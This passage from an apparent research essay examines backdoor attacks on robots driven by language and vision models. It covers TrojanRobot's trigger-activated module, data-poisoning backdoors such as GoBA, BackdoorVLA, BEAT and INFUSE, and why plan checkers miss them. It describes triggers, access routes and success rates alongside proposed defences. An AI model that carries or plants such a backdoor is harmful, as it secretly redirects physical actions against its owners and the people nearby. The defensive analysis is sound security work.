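Fine-tuning or pruning the backdoor module is also an odd defense, because an owner who knows which component to treat could remove it instead, and the robot would work as its designers intended. The two methods make sense only for an owner who believes the module does something useful, or who retrains every model in the robot as a routine precaution.

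### What the surveys call it

How people classify the attack affects where they look for a defence. *Robot Collapse* presents it as a supply-chain attack, which enters through a component the victim gets from someone else. Two surveys agree. One of them, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), puts TrojanRobot under model supply-chain attacks, a category that also includes tampered API wrappers and integration scripts. However, it describes only a maliciously trained module and gives a blue cube as one of the triggers. That trigger belongs to the prime scheme, whose module needs no malicious training. A reader of the survey could therefore conclude that checking the model's weights is enough to stop the attack.

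*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the first point at which the attacker gains control. For TrojanRobot this is the supply chain, even though the trigger later arrives through the camera. That seems right, because the camera works properly throughout, and making it more reliable would also make the trigger more reliable.

The exception is *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026), a survey whose table of backdoors lists TrojanRobot as data poisoning against a vision-language-action model, tested on a UR3e and on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. TrojanRobot was tested on a UR3e, but it attacks modular robots, its simulations used four other systems, and it leaves the training data of the robot's own models untouched. The data poisoning label partly fits the vanilla scheme, in which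 the attacker fine-tunes a separate model on poisoned examples, but not the prime scheme, which involves no training. An owner who took the label literally might search the robot's training data for bad examples and find nothing wrong.

### Checks between the modules

Wang and colleagues did not test the checks that seem best suited to stopping their attack, so what follows is inference from how the attack works.

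The simplest defense is to list every model, prompt and outside connection in the robot and check what each is for. Huang and colleagues call for rigorous auditing before a robot goes into use, and an audit for this attack would include such a list. The prime scheme would be especially easy to detect this way. Its prompt is readable, and it adds three model requests to every instruction, even when no trigger is present, so an auditor could find them by comparing the robot's traffic with its design.

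Another check compares the text the planner sends with the text the perception module receives. These match in a clean robot, but an attack can change "rubbish, bin" to "bin, rubbish" along the way. The check needs no AI model or knowledge of the trigger, and it would catch all three prime attacks whenever they changed the text. It could also give a warning before any attack, because the language model that writes the names back may alter the wording slightly in ordinary use.

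Checking only the format would not be enough. Several systems require commands to follow a strict structure so that the next component can reject anything malformed, but a command like "Bin, rubbish" is well formed and would pass.

The comparison has to be outside the attacker's control. In the TrojanRobot scenario, the outside provider writes the code that joins the modules, so it could record the original text at both ends. The owner, or a different company, would need to get the planner's answer and the perception module's input directly from the services that handle them. This is inconvenient but much easier than analysing the weights of a neural network.

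An owner could also search for the trigger. Liu and colleagues recommend this in their survey because good performance on ordinary tasks is no evidence against a backdoor designed to preserve it. For TrojanRobot, a tester could show the robot a few hundred household objects in different colours and watch for a change in the object names. The tester couldn't try every possible object, but GPT-4o's false alarms would help, since an object that merely resembles the trigger might set off the backdoor.

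A second photograph might be enough to expose the vanilla scheme, because the small model's accuracy on triggered pictures fell to zero only at the steepest camera angles, 60 to 75 degrees. A robot that took one picture from above and another from a low angle would get two different lists whenever the attack succeeded only in the first. There is no comparable angle test for GPT-4o, which would probably recognise a CD from most directions.

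### Checking the action against the instruction

A more general defence is to check whether the robot is about to do what the user requested. Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested a version of this against the backdoor in their robot car by adding a second language model that compared each command with the request. The attack's success rate fell from 83% to 20%, but the car's response time rose from less than one second to eight or nine seconds.

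That delay would be unacceptable in a moving car, but it matters less for a desktop arm that needs only one check per instruction and already waits for several models to respond. The result is also encouraging for defending against TrojanRobot, but the two attacks corrupt different things. In the car, the second model could read the wrong command, whereas TrojanRobot leaves the plan correct, so a checker that read the plan would approve it.

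Many existing safeguards check the robot's plan, so they have difficulty with an attack that leaves the plan alone and changes what its words refer to. PROTEA, for example, places an independent language model between the planner and the part of the robot that carries out the plan. RoboGuard turns safety rules into formal logic and repairs plans that violate them. According to Huang and colleagues, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%. Neither system's results are much evidence of how well it would stop this kind of attack.

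Applying a safety rule later in the chain would help in some cases. A rule against carrying a knife to a person could stop the intentional attack if it were applied to the rewritten target, but it would not stop the robot from putting the bin in the rubbish. The permutation and stagnation attacks mostly produce actions that are useless but not dangerous, so a safety rule would usually miss them. Detecting them requires checking the action against the user's request.

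The most suitable defence would check the arm's target position before it moves. A separate vision model would identify the object there, and the arm would stop if that object didn't match the plan, for example if the plan was to grasp the rubbish but the arm was heading for the bin. This would work against all three attacks, whatever the trigger, and would also catch ordinary mistakes by the perception module. Even owners who don't fear an attack have a reason to install the check, because the best unattacked robot in the physical experiments still failed about one task in nine.

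The second vision model also makes mistakes. If it were as unreliable as OWLv2 or MiniGPT-v2 was in those experiments, it would constantly stop the arm. It must also receive the user's instruction and the camera image through a separate channel, because a dishonest provider could otherwise alter those too. Liu and colleagues similarly note in their survey that a judge that shares a model or a source of information with the planner may share its vulnerabilities.

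Of the 61 defences in the same survey, 46 cover the interface where a model's decisions become actions, and only 12 cover the supply chain. Many of those 46 look for collisions, unreachable positions or signs of failure. An arm that smoothly carries the wrong object to the wrong place might pass all of these checks.

### Robots with a single model

A vision-language-action model produces the robot's movements directly from camera images and an instruction. It has no planner that sends a list of object names to a separate perception module, so TrojanRobot has no list to change.

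A similar attack might still work if the attacker added a module that rewrote the user's instruction whenever a yellow CD was in view, then passed it to the model. This would require the same access as TrojanRobot, and the owner could detect it by comparing the instructions entering and leaving the module. It might also be less effective, because a model trained on a limited set of tasks may be unable to follow a rewritten instruction such as "put the bin in the rubbish". Wang and colleagues tested only modular robots, so this remains a guess.

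Researchers have instead put backdoors inside the model. GoBA, published in October 2025, needs access only to the training data. The attacker contributes demonstrations in which a particular object is present and the arm performs an action the attacker chose. On LIBERO, the resulting model achieved the attacker's goal in 97% of trials with the object in view, and its performance on ordinary tasks did not fall. In their survey, Liu and colleagues also record a test on a real robot, while Li and colleagues list only LIBERO.

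BackdoorVLA appeared a month later as part of AttackVLA, a benchmark that compares attacks on these models. It also poisons the training data, and its trigger can include both something in the picture and words in the instruction. The attacker again aims to make the robot carry out a long sequence of actions fixed in advance. The attack succeeded in 58% of trials on average and in all trials on some tasks. Li and colleagues report testing it on LIBERO and a Franka arm, and say the model performs normally on clean inputs.

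BEAT, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, attacks a design between the two. Its targets are agents in simulated homes that use a vision-language model to choose each step, such as picking something up or walking to another room. When a certain household object comes into view, the agent abandons its task and follows the attacker's plan over many steps. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time, and the agents remained good at their normal work. The attacker needs more than a few bad examples, because the method includes a training stage that teaches the model to distinguish scenes with the trigger from similar scenes without it. A realistic attacker would therefore be someone who trains a model and gives or sells it to others.

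| Attack | Access needed | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRobot, intentional | The robot's software at installation | UR3e arm | 0 to 83%, depending on the perception model |
| GoBA | Training data | LIBERO | 97% |
| BackdoorVLA | Training data | LIBERO, Franka arm | 58% on average |
| BEAT | The model's training | Simulated homes | Up to 80% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because one is an average over tasks, another is the best result obtained, and the robots and goals all differ. The later studies do show that an ordinary object can serve as a trigger without a separate module to detect it.

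GoBA's rate is high because its attacker shows the model how to perform the malicious task during training. TrojanRobot's attacker relies on whatever the robot can already do. But TrojanRobot can interfere with instructions its attacker never anticipated, whereas GoBA and BackdoorVLA lead to actions the attacker chose beforehand.

### Defending a single model

A vision-language-action model has no messages between modules to compare, so its owner loses the easiest check. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that such a model may never produce a plan in words, and in that case rules can be enforced only on its movements. Some backdoors are designed to make those movements look normal too, such as FlowHijack, which was tested on LIBERO in 2026 and trains the model so that its triggered movements resemble its ordinary ones.

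Buyers often fine-tune these models for their own robots, but this is no more dependable a way to remove the backdoor than it was for TrojanRobot's small module. INFUSE, another attack from 2026, places the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes, and has been tested in simulation and on a real robot.

Owners who run the model on their own computer still have an advantage because they can inspect its weights and internal activity. Li and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that backdoor attacks had reached this area but defences had not yet done so, and their table for robot control lists only one defence, from 2023. The August survey by Liu and colleagues includes two newer ones. TrustVLA looks for the part of the image causing the suspicious behaviour and paints over that part. Bera looks for abnormal attention, where the model gives one part of the image far more weight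 than it should, and reconstructs that part before the model acts.

Both are better suited to everyday objects used as triggers than blur or compression, because they try to remove the whole object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. However, the evidence for TrustVLA comes from simulation, and a method that paints over objects could erase something the robot needs.

The idea might also help with TrojanRobot, even when the model is available only through an API. A tester could paint out the objects in a picture one at a time and see whether the names sent to the perception module change. Removing a cup should not change "rubbish, bin". If removing the CD restores the correct order, the tester has found both the backdoor and its trigger.

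A checker can also compare the action with the instruction when a single model controls the robot, but it detects a mismatch later. A modular robot computes a target position before it moves, so the checker can identify what is there before the arm starts moving. A vision-language-action model usually outputs a short stretch of movement at a time and doesn't have to output a target position. The checker has to infer the target from the movement, and an attack such as DropVLA, which makes the gripper open when the trigger appears, may be over before the checker can respond.
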